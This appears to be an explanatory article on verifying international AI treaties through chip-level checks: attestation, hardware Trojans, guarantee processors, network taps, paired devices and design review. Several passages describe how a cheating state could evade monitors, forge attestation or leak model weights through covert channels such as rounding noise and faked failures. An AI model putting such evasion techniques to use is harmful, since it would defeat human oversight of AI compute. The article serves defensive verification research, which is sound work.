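# Hardware backdoors and open tools for detecting them as a basis for verifying international AI treaties

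## What an AI treaty would have to check, and what a hardware backdoor is

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. In recent years, a small field of researchers has studied how states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence if the United States, China and others ever decide to limit what they train or deploy. The most powerful AI systems need thousands of specialised chips running for months in large data centres, so most proposals rely on evidence from the chips themselves or from monitoring devices attached to them. That evidence can be trusted only as far as the hardware that produces it.

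A hardware backdoor is a hidden function in a chip or device that lets someone bypass its stated behaviour. A state that could plant one in the chips a treaty relies on could use it to cheat undetected or to spy on the other side. Before two governments relied on such a chip, engineers from both would have to inspect it together for hidden functions, using tools that both sides trust. Researchers disagree about whether this can work. Some think that rivals could come to trust the same chip if they inspect it well enough. Others advise designing the whole system so that rivals don't have to trust the same chip.

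### The rule, the prover and the verifier

Two rival states could agree on various rules for large AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through three sample goals: locating the AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of a safety test belong to the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, gives a longer list that includes regular tests for dangerous capabilities, a halt on any model whose risks nobody can manage, public disclosure of all leading models, and limits on models for military use. These different rules require much of the same checking. The inspecting side has to learn which models, data and code the other side's chips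 used, so that it can run the agreed tests on them.

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover is the party whose AI hardware is being examined, and the verifier checks whether the prover keeps the agreement. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be the other government or a third party. In a treaty between two states, each would normally be both prover and verifier.

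The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of the chips obey the rule and that there are no large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Trusted chips don't help with a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A reader raised this objection in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online exchange about one verification proposal. The respondent agreed that the problem is important and comes first, and considered it more political than technical.

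Even known data centres are hard to check for compliance. A satellite photograph shows a facility's rough size, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that general-purpose hardware can run both permitted and forbidden work. Visiting the site would not show which work it had run either. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

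*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, is more optimistic about inspectors. It claims that they could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide if they had digital records, physical access to the hardware and the right to question staff. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that more access can often replace missing technology. This is plausible for large violations that involve many people, but it assumes access that states guard closely, since the models, data and code are themselves secret. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because what a state reveals to show its compliance may also make it less secure. They expect a person walking through a data centre to see the building's layout, the inventory and the cabling, but hardly anything sensitive. States can easily accept such a visit because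 it reveals so little, but for the same reason it doesn't show the verifier what the chips compute. Some device has to observe the computation and release only an agreed answer.

### What each side fears from the device

The verifier fears a false report, in which a device certifies that the chips are doing permitted work while they do something else. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the hardest case as a prover that secretly runs an approved model for forbidden purposes. He reasons that a system able to catch this would also catch an unapproved model or a covert training run.

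The prover fears a leak, because monitoring equipment with enough access to be useful may also have access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), training data or users' messages. Cankaya assumes, as a worst case, that the verifier wants to steal them.

The prover also fears losing control of its own hardware. Under proposals for offline licensing, a chip would lose some of its functions unless it regularly received a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses such licences and chips that report their location, which could show that exported chips have not reached a forbidden buyer. A state that runs imported chips may see these features as ways for foreigners to disable and track them. In 2025, China's internet regulator raised a related suspicion with Nvidia about its H20 chip. Baker and colleagues accept the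 danger and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A device that the prover or the verifier built alone would reassure its builder but give the other side little assurance. This is why so much of the literature is about whether both could trust the same device.

### Attestation and the root of trust

Devices usually report on themselves through attestation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as cryptographically signed evidence from hardware components about their identity, configuration and operating state. Commercial processors already offer it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) names Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, each of which can produce a signed measurement of a whole virtual machine, including any model weights inside it.

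A typical scheme works as follows:

1. When the device starts, a small piece of code that the factory fixed in the chip computes a hash of the next piece of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes.
2. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on up the chain.
3. The device signs the resulting measurements with a private key that it keeps inside the chip.
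4. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, then compares the measurements with reference values for the approved software.

The root of trust is the small chip or circuit at the bottom of this chain, and every later check assumes that it behaves correctly. The scheme is sound if it does, but a state-level opponent has several ways to subvert it. MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart warns that current chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key, which would let the attacker forge the chip's location reports. Baker and colleagues add that firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) measures itself during start-up, so malicious firmware might hide its own malicious parts. The reference values are also a weak point, because they normally come from the chip's designer, whom the verifier may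 not trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce these values together by emulating a compliant start-up on a system that protects both sides' secrets.

A backdoor in the root of trust would be worse than any of these, because the device could attach a valid signature to a false report. Cryptographic checks would not detect this, so the verifier would have to examine the circuit.

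### How a chip is made, and who could add something

A chip passes through many hands before it reaches a data centre. The table lists the main steps and the people at each one who could add or change something.

| Step | What comes out of it | Who could insert something |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description of what the chip must do | The design company, or a government that directs it |
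| RTL (register-transfer level) | The human-readable source code of the digital circuits | The company's engineers, and outside suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks |
| Netlist | The list of logic gates and connections that design software produces from the RTL | Whoever supplies or runs the design software, and contractors who edit the result |
| Layout (GDSII) | The geometric drawing of every chip layer, ready for the factory | The team or contractor that places and connects the gates |
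| Masks | The patterned plates that carry each layer's drawing onto the silicon wafer | The mask maker, after everyone else has approved the drawing |
| Fabrication | Finished circuits on the wafer, which the factory cuts into dies | The factory, through changed shapes or changed materials |
| Packaging | One or more dies in a housing with external connections | The assembly and test company, which could add or exchange a die |
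| Firmware | The low-level software, part of it fixed permanently in the chip | The chip designer, the board maker, and anyone holding the key that signs updates |
| Delivery | Boards and servers installed in the data centre | Shippers, server builders and installers, who could exchange or alter parts |

Research on attacks covers much of this range. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on finding malicious changes in RTL, lists the specification, the RTL, the netlist, physical design and manufacturing as possible points of entry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues which found that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The survey's examples of attacks include malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, a substituted die inside the package, and changes to dopants,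 the impurities added to silicon to set how its transistors behave. Nobody can patch any of these once the chip is in use.

The order of the steps matters to the joint team because each check covers only part of the chain. Engineers can read every line of the RTL and still miss a change the mask maker made later. If they only check that a finished chip matches its layout, they can miss a backdoor that was already in the RTL, because the layout and the chip would both contain it. When the designer is untrusted, Baker and colleagues therefore ask for separate findings that the manufactured hardware matches the claimed design and that the claimed design is free of backdoors.

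### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit and one way to create a backdoor. It usually has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition such as an unusual input or internal state, and a payload, which then alters what the circuit does. Until the trigger activates, the chip behaves as specified.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence against hardware backdoors because a trigger can depend on a single rare input. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to one of 2<sup>n</sup> possible input combinations, where n is the number of input bits involved. With n = 64 there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> combinations, and a tester trying a billion every second would need roughly 585 years. Factory tests cover only a tiny fraction of these combinations and are designed to find manufacturing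 faults, which are not deliberately hidden.

The trigger has to be rare and, in this example, the payload has to reach an output, so both leave traces in the structure of the circuit. An analyst with the netlist can search for gates that depend on unusually many signals and have a path to an output, without activating the Trojan. *TrojanLoC* adds that Trojans often sit in small, seldom active parts of the RTL, where simulation and testing are weakest, so these parts deserve more attention than their size suggests. Structural search is limited, however, because triggers and payloads can be analog as well as digital, and a permanent weakening of, say, the circuit that generates secret keys would need no trigger.

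*TrojanLoC* sorts Trojans by effect into four types, which match the two parties' fears fairly well. The verifier worries about a change of function, which could make a monitoring device report falsely, while the prover worries about information leakage. Denial of service would amount to the hidden off switch, and degraded performance would be a less obvious form of the same sabotage. The verifier also has to consider that a designer could understate a chip's speed, which requires no Trojan. Baker and colleagues note that this would undermine any attempt to account for a data centre's total computation.

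### Backdoors, flaws and undocumented features

The joint team will find accidental flaws, which are mistakes or physical weaknesses that let an attacker do what the design was supposed to prevent. Baker and colleagues mention one that Apple could not repair with a software update because it was in the boot ROM, the start-up code that the factory permanently writes into a chip. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language essay on Cankaya's proposal, describes Rowhammer, an effect in which reading rows of computer memory in a certain rhythm flips bits in neighbouring rows. The effect comes from the physics of dense memory, but a careful attacker can choose which bits to flip.

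An undocumented feature is one the maker built on purpose but left out of the public description. A typical example is a factory test mode, which may be harmless or switched off before sale, or may give anyone who knows about it full access to the chip's internal state. A deliberate backdoor, by contrast, is meant to let someone bypass the chip's stated behaviour without the user's knowledge.

Whether a flaw was deliberate hardly matters for the treaty's security, because an intelligence service can exploit a mistake as readily as a planted backdoor, and a competent service would try to make its backdoor look like a mistake. It matters a great deal for the treaty's survival, since one side may be about to accuse the other of cheating. Cankaya discusses this as the attribution problem. A mismatch does not show whether it came from an evasion attempt, a random bit error or faulty analysis software.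 If cheats can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters them, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms, and agreeing in advance on steps of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves open what those steps should be.

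### Why the treaty case is harder than commercial chip security

Baker and colleagues describe a treaty threat in which one government may direct the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user to collude against the verifier. Many of the computer security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually study. Hardware security researchers often assume that the factory or the assembly company is untrusted but the designer is honest, and commercial buyers seldom worry about all the parties at once.

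This difference rules out several shortcuts. The verifier cannot leave it to the designer to check the layout against the source code, or rely on the chip's built-in performance counters instead of measuring its power use from outside. It also has to search the software for tricks, which a user who wrote the software could skip. Even routine maintenance is difficult, because the designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates and could sign a malicious one, so the verifier needs a way to revoke the designer's keys.

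Which companies count as hostile depends on where the chips are and who made them. A Chinese verifier inspecting American-designed chips in an American data centre has to suspect the whole supply chain. If the same chips are in a Chinese data centre, the American verifier may trust the designer, while the Chinese prover has reason to suspect it. Cankaya applies the same assumption to both sides, treating each as a pact between a government and all its domestic companies.

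The treaty also gives the defender some advantages. On-site inspection, which few chip buyers could demand, becomes possible, and both parties want to remain in the agreement, or at least to appear to. Cankaya borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only when unlikely to be caught. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the harm to the cheater from exposure and *G* the expected gain from cheating, then cheating is not worthwhile as long as *p* × *C* > *G*. An imperfect defence can therefore still deter cheating. The argument is good, but it requires a large *C*, and a state that expected a decisive military lead from cheating might put *G* very high. Cankaya also points out that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably.

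He concludes from this threat model that the field should strongly de-prioritise trying to make general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states both trust. He points to a published Trojan that alters only dopants, adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, and to three decades of nuclear arms control research in which only extremely simple chips succeeded. He proposes instead that each state rely on its own chips and that the two compare results across simple optical parts both can inspect.

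Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no backdoor in dozens of samples would not show that the remaining chips are safe. They say that simpler chips, made with older and larger features, could feasibly be inspected, and that the two sides could build an advanced chip together if they found a way to protect the factories' trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think the problems posed by an untrusted designer may be solvable with research that has not yet been done.

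These positions differ less than they appear to. All sides are pessimistic about proving that an existing leading-edge AI chip has no backdoor, and even the sceptics accept that something very small can be checked. It remains unclear how much a chip can do before inspection stops being convincing.

### What "open" means

Researchers often propose open tools as the answer to mutual suspicion, but "open" can mean several things. An open design is one whose source files anyone may read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to use OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust, in a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside an AI chip and monitor its instructions and data. The paper cautions that such a processor would become a single point of failure.

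An open inspection method is a published procedure, including its software, that each state can repeat with its own machines and staff. Open reference data are the published results that an inspector should expect to find, such as the chip's layout, the hashes of its approved firmware, or images of a sample known to be good. They may also include circuits with known Trojans on which both sides can test a detector.

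The joint team would want all of these, because each is weak alone. An open design does not prove that a particular chip was built to it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source root of trust might be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected as it needs to be. Only an inspection can rule this out, and inspectors need reference data to compare the chip with. If only one side supplied those data, the other would have to take its rival's word.

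Openness also has drawbacks. Chip designers regard their layouts as valuable secrets, although Baker and colleagues observe that much leading AI chip design has reportedly been stolen already, which may limit the further loss. They also concede that published details could help a prover find ways to fool the checks, especially if there is no time to make them airtight. They tentatively suggest publishing some details for general scrutiny and keeping others confidential, so that a cheating prover faces checks it does not know about. A confidential check can reassure the state that runs it, but it is much less useful in a dispute because the accused side could not examine the evidence against it.

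## Choosing which chips have to be trusted

Searching a chip for backdoors is slow and expensive, so the joint team should first decide which chips need it. That depends on whether the treaty's evidence comes from the AI chips themselves, from a small security processor sealed in beside each of them, from instruments attached to the data centre's cables and power supply, or from pairs of devices whose outputs have to match. If the evidence comes from the AI chips, both governments may have to trust millions of the most complex chips made. With paired devices, each government trusts a different device in the pair, so there might be no chip that both have to trust.

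### Security features inside the AI chip

The on-chip option relies on secure boot, which goes further than attestation by preventing the chip from running system software that lacks an approved signature. The approved software can then keep records for the verifier. Baker and colleagues sketch a design in which the prover declares whether each job is training or inference (running a finished model) and which memory locations hold the model and data. The system software checks the declaration against the code and data in use, then signs a certificate. A counter in secure storage records how many certificates the chip has issued, so the prover can't delete one undetected.

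The verifier could examine the logged data through Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties give encrypted data to one agreed program and see only its result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this feature with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially.

This option has the great advantage of observing the computation directly, while every other method infers it from outside. But the start-up circuit and signing key would have to be sound in every AI chip, and in the ordinary processors (CPUs) that direct them. A prover could also mix doctored chips into a cluster of sound ones and pass data between them without logging it, so the chips would need to check one another's certificates. If the chips are imported, the prover also has to worry that the logging features could leak its work.

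Nvidia, Huawei, Google and others have built or announced some form of Confidential Computing, so part of this hardware exists. Its security record is poor. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's products for Confidential Computing and hardware roots of trust. Nobody can patch a flaw in the circuit itself, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

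Using one chip both to do the work and to check it also creates a conflict of interest for the manufacturer. Better security may mean a slower chip or a later release, and customers mostly pay for speed. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws that a prover could exploit, although they allow that existing mechanisms might be good enough.

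### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The trusted function could instead move to a separate, much simpler chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this called flexHEG. The simpler chip, or guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read everything going in or out and some of the AI chip's internal state. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both chips and their memory.

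If someone tried to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Guarantee processors in different devices would exchange authenticated messages and combine their records. They could then certify, for example, that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the actual amount.

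Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure. The AI chip matters less because all its communications pass through the guarantee processor, though a doctored AI chip might still misreport its internal state. This leaves much less to inspect, but the enclosure is difficult to inspect. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the guarantee processor's logic and software to be relatively easy to check once they have been designed. They are less hopeful about physical defences, which rest on less established science and are harder to prove correct.

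They suggest that rivals may have to design the enclosure together from scratch, with engineers justifying every choice to the other side. Publishing a finished design may not settle suspicions of a subtle weakness. Two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, were public, yet people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened them.

How many devices an attacker needs to compromise depends on the aim. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a model would take many doctored chips, while removing a powerful model from the protected system might take only one. This makes flexHEG demanding for the prover, whose most valuable secrets would be only as safe as the weakest enclosure.

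A full flexHEG would require new hardware and probably several years of work. For an interim version, Petrie and colleagues suggest a custom network card serving as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers, protected by locks, seals and cameras instead of a purpose-built enclosure. They accept that rivals could not fully trust this system, partly because nobody would have overseen how its chips were made. Even a perfect version could not reveal how people use the results of a computation. For example, a program that searches for security holes performs much the same computation whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

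### Network taps and analog sensors

Off-chip methods leave the AI chips as they are and attach separate instruments. A network tap copies data passing along a cable. An analog sensor measures physical properties such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.

A tap reveals the most when it is close to the chip, but it is also hardest to install there. Baker and colleagues estimate that links between an AI chip and its memory, or between neighbouring AI chips, carry data on the order of terabytes per second. These links are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them to allow taps. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to reach, but they reveal less. At that rate, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep random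 samples or process the data as they arrived. The verifier would then have to show from those data that the cluster ran only the declared code, which is still an unsolved problem.

Sensors allow a cruder check. The verifier estimates from power readings how much computing the chips did and compares it with the declared work. If the prover is also running something else, the declared jobs will seem to run too slowly or use too much electricity. Power readings can't show whether a declaration is true, so the verifier would also re-run random parts of the declared jobs to see whether they produce the claimed results. A prover could still cheat by padding its declared code with useless operations, skipping them when it ran the job, and using the spare capacity for something forbidden. Baker and colleagues recommend off-chip methods mainly where a small amount of undeclared computing would not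 matter much.

Both sides still have to trust the instruments. The verifier needs accurate readings, and the prover needs to know that no other information leaves the building. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides vet and then compare with the finished devices. The instruments would still need electronics that both sides trust, but these could be simpler, and their makers could put security ahead of speed.

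The computers that analyse the readings are more complex. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier supply and secure these machines, while the prover controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The verifier may want to repeat the prover's work on the same type of AI chip, but that chip could contain a backdoor that reproduces a false result. To avoid this, the prover could convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts. The verifier could also emulate the suspect chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

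Sensors and server-level taps can be fitted to existing data centres. A precise system might need one device per AI chip, or millions in total. One device per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

### Paired devices whose outputs must match

The two sides could each supply a device, instead of agreeing on one, and accept a result only when both devices produce it. Aarne and Petrie consider this for flexHEG. Each AI chip would have two guarantee processors that follow the same specification, one from each bloc, and would lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other behaved in the same way. Other countries could also rely on the system if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

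Something still has to compare the two outputs, and both sides must be sure nobody has altered it. Aarne and Petrie's proposal therefore needs an enclosure that both sides trust, which might consist of nested shells from different blocs. They leave the technical details open.

Cankaya applies the same principle outside the AI hardware. His proposal is easiest to understand by following a single request. Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre:

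1. **Tap.** The question enters through a fibre that the verifier's network tap watches, and the answer leaves through the same link. The tap can't pick out this exchange. It sees a stream of bytes that also contains file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' traffic.
2. **Hash.** The tap computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends out only the hashes. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message. Both sides record the arrival times themselves.
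3. **Prover's recomputation.** The prover receives a copy of the hashes and computes them again from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice anything extra. Its equipment also converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a different time. This removes any message hidden in the light's wavelength or timing. The prover keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which request.
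4. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed evaluation area inside the data centre.
5. **Two evaluations.** The prover supplies the original bytes and a record of the model, software and other settings. A computer that the prover trusts and another that the verifier trusts each check the bytes against the hashes, run the model again and test whether the use was permitted.
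6. **Agreed output.** The computers compare their verdicts. If they match, the result leaves through another link that both sides can observe. When everything is in order, the result need contain only the hashes the verifier asked about.

If the prover can't produce the right bytes, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate. They also investigate if the two computers disagree, in which case no verdict is released. Cankaya recommends using at least three computers in practice, with a third party supplying the extra one.

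The trusted part of each evaluation computer can be small, because it can pass the heavy calculations to an ordinary, untrusted AI accelerator without revealing the answer the prover claimed. A doctored accelerator then can't copy that answer, so it has to do the calculation to match it.

Earlier projects have designed systems that compute with untrusted processors. Cankaya describes SAFER PATH, in which a small trusted base managed a program across banks of commercial processors that might contain Trojans. The concept relied on physically different processors, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture). It therefore demonstrated the architecture but did not test whether varied hardware would defeat a real Trojan. TrustGuard placed a "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world to repeat the processor's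 arithmetic before releasing any output. The sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, though its designers assumed that everyone trusted it.

### Why splitters, one-way links and enclosures need joint inspection

In Cankaya's design, one party owns and trusts each chip that handles sensitive data, and the other party monitors its output. The verifier's tap might contain a backdoor for stealing the prover's data, but it would have to send the data through a fibre whose signal the prover copies and retransmits. If the prover's retransmitter changed a hash, the verifier would notice, because it receives a copy of the retransmitted signal.

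Neither side can confirm from these copies alone that it is seeing everything. A faulty splitter might send different signals to the two sides, a supposedly one-way link might carry light backwards, or the prover might have hidden another cable behind a wall. Both sides therefore have to inspect the splitters, the links and the walls.

Two of them, the optical splitter and the data diode, are very simple. The simplest kind of splitter consists of glass fibres with their cores fused together. It has no logic circuit in which to hide a Trojan, and Cankaya expects inspectors to be able to check it with a microscope. A data diode allows data to move in only one direction. One way to make it is to put a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end. The prover can also use splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. Inspectors can replace a part and take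 the original to a laboratory without shutting down the system.

Enclosures are much harder to inspect. Governments have standards for shielded rooms that protect secrets, but Cankaya acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to add similar protection to data centres on a massive scale.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* develops the tap into a more complete gateway. The gateway hashes the contents of each packet and rewrites the header fields in which the prover could hide a message. Some of these fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. So each side commits to a number before revealing it, and they then combine the two. Both sides can check through splitters that the gateway used the result.

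Nobody has built this gateway. Its designers simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at that higher speed with a programmable network switch, so the speed itself seems achievable. Cankaya is the paper's first author, so the paper adds detail to his proposal but doesn't independently support it.

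Paired devices also leave each government with a difficult inspection problem. Cankaya advises each side to distrust any information-processing chip it did not make and assemble at home. Even a tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. He says securing such processors for a single government takes years and expensive infrastructure. A country without suitable factories would have to trust an ally's chips or inspect foreign ones.

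The table compares the four options.

| Option | What must be free of backdoors | For whom | Can it be fitted to existing AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the AI chip | The start-up circuit and signing key in every AI chip and its CPUs | Mainly the verifier, and also the prover if the chips are imported | Only where the built-in features are secure enough |
| Guarantee processor (flexHEG) | The guarantee processor and the enclosure | Both sides | Partly, with network cards and seals; the full version needs new hardware |
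| Network taps and analog sensors | The instruments and the computers that analyse their data | The verifier for accuracy, the prover for secrecy | Yes at server level; taps between chips need a redesign |
| Paired devices outside the AI chips | Each side's own taps and computers; also the splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Each side for its own chips, both sides for the shared parts | Yes in principle, though nobody has built a complete system |

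### The costs of redundancy

Two computers can get different results from the same calculation even when both work as intended. Computers round the numbers they use in AI models, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. That small difference may change which word a model chooses next. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the prover can hide messages in them.

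The potential leak is large. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* takes an estimate of about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of a word) from earlier research, and applies it to 200,000 AI chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At this rate, a prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip runs at full capacity and that the prover controls all the outputs.

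The obvious remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Cankaya says the prover can do this for inference by avoiding a few unpredictable operations and recording details such as the software version and the number of requests the chip handled together. He has used an emulator to reproduce the exact results of a small model, Qwen3 4B, but the emulator is not yet efficient.

A reader of his draft objected that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek had made its V4 inference code fully deterministic. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until the methods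 for training are ready. A treaty that limited training would therefore have to wait for those methods or rely on other checks.

Either side can also send information by making something fail. For example, if the verifier's evaluation computer deliberately gives a wrong verdict, the mismatch prevents the result from leaving, and the verifier learns one bit from the missing output. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, because this computer has access to the prover's models and customer data. He suggests agreeing on a limit for such faults and investigating when a device exceeds it.

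The prover could fake hardware failures for the same purpose. Figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 suggest that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips might have about 96 genuine failures a day. The prover could send up to 13 bits with each failure by choosing where a response breaks off. This adds up to about a thousand bits a day, enough for a sentence or two.

Physical guarding may be the greatest burden. The design assumes that data can leave only through the monitored links, but computers can also leak information through radio waves, power lines and heat, and the prover owns the building. Guards would therefore have to prevent the prover from communicating secretly with its own machines. Cankaya thinks it more realistic to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years,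 but the same channel could carry about ten megabytes of text a day, roughly twenty novels. Such a limit would stop a prover from smuggling out a model, but not from asking an approved model for a forbidden plan and reading the answer. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, so his system also needs checks on what the chips are doing inside the building.

### Should researchers stop pursuing mutually trusted processors?

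Cankaya's advice concerns general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, and his case for these is strong. The published dopant Trojan shows how little an attacker may need to change. One reader replied that statistical tests of the chip's random numbers would probably have exposed that Trojan, but accepted the wider point that attackers are creative. A test for each known Trojan doesn't help much, because the next one may work differently.

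His approach should also be faster to deploy than a new AI chip, which takes years to develop. He wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. But these figures are goals, because nobody has built the system yet, and installation could begin only after engineers had solved the problems of guarding and exact repetition.

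The best argument for continuing with on-chip checks is that they can do things paired taps can't. A gateway at the edge of a data centre makes it harder to remove the results of forbidden work, but it doesn't stop the work, which a trustworthy AI chip could record directly. Chips could also help with hidden data centres, which taps can't monitor. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would not run forbidden work and would need regular licences wherever they were. The verifier would still have to find factories and older chips that lacked the feature, and the prover would still fear a foreign off switch.

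The two approaches would also fail in different circumstances. A hidden radio transmitter could defeat a system of paired taps, but would not by itself corrupt the records inside an uncompromised AI chip. A backdoor in the AI chip could falsify those records, but would not necessarily falsify the readings of an external power meter. Baker and colleagues recommend several independent layers of verification for this reason.

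Extending Cankaya's advice to all mutually trusted chips would go too far. A small, jointly inspected chip could compare the outputs of paired guarantee processors, or let a country without its own factories take part. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also says that transparent designs and supply chains could create mutual trust in some components and add another defence, although the gateway doesn't depend on that trust. The joint team should concentrate on chips whose task is narrow enough for engineers to examine the entire design.

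## Checking a chip's design before it is made

Suppose an engineer at the design company adds a few lines to a monitoring chip's RTL that make the chip release its signing key whenever it receives a certain 64-bit number from the network. The design software turns those lines into gates in the layout, and the factory manufactures them. An inspector who later images every transistor will find that the chip matches its layout. Comparing the chips with one another would not help either. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, points out that this method finds chips that differ from the rest, and here every chip has the same Trojan.

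The layout is a useful reference only if the joint team can trace it to source code that engineers from both sides have examined. The team has to obtain the complete RTL, review it, prove certain properties of it, and confirm that the netlist implements the RTL and the layout implements the netlist.

### Obtaining and reviewing the RTL

The team needs the exact files the company used to build the chip and the settings of its design software. Each government can keep a hash of these files, so nobody can substitute another version later.

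The company may not have the whole source, because chip designers buy ready-made blocks for common functions. Flashbots gives the memory controller and clock circuits as examples. Designers often license them from suppliers such as Cadence, Synopsys and Rambus, and may not publish them. Some blocks arrive only as encrypted code or as finished layout.

The team could replace a closed block with an open one, which is usually slower, or ask the supplier to let inspectors read the source at the supplier's premises. If neither is possible, it could treat the block as untrusted and design the rest of the chip around it. For example, a monitoring chip could encrypt its records before they reach a closed memory controller. The controller might still lose data, but it couldn't read them. This doesn't work for a block that handles keys or executes instructions, so the team should insist on seeing the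 source for those blocks.

RTL is fairly readable in small pieces. Flashbots quotes this line:

`assign F = ~((A & B) | (C & D));`

It sets F to 0 when A and B are both 1, or when C and D are both 1, and to 1 otherwise. A reviewer can check all 16 combinations by hand. But a processor's design has many thousands of lines of code, and a backdoor may depend on how distant lines interact. So reviewers would ask what each register is for and what can write to it, and would be suspicious of undocumented commands and unexplained constants.

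A backdoor can also use behaviour that the specification leaves undefined. Many control circuits step through a short list of states, and designers often give each state its own bit. A circuit with ten states then needs ten bits, which can form 1,024 patterns, but it uses only ten of them. Flashbots warns that an attacker could hide information in the unused patterns. If the source doesn't define what happens in those patterns, a reviewer may have no incorrect line to find. The team can reduce this risk by requiring the designers to define every pattern and make the unused ones trigger an error.

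### Proving properties of the design

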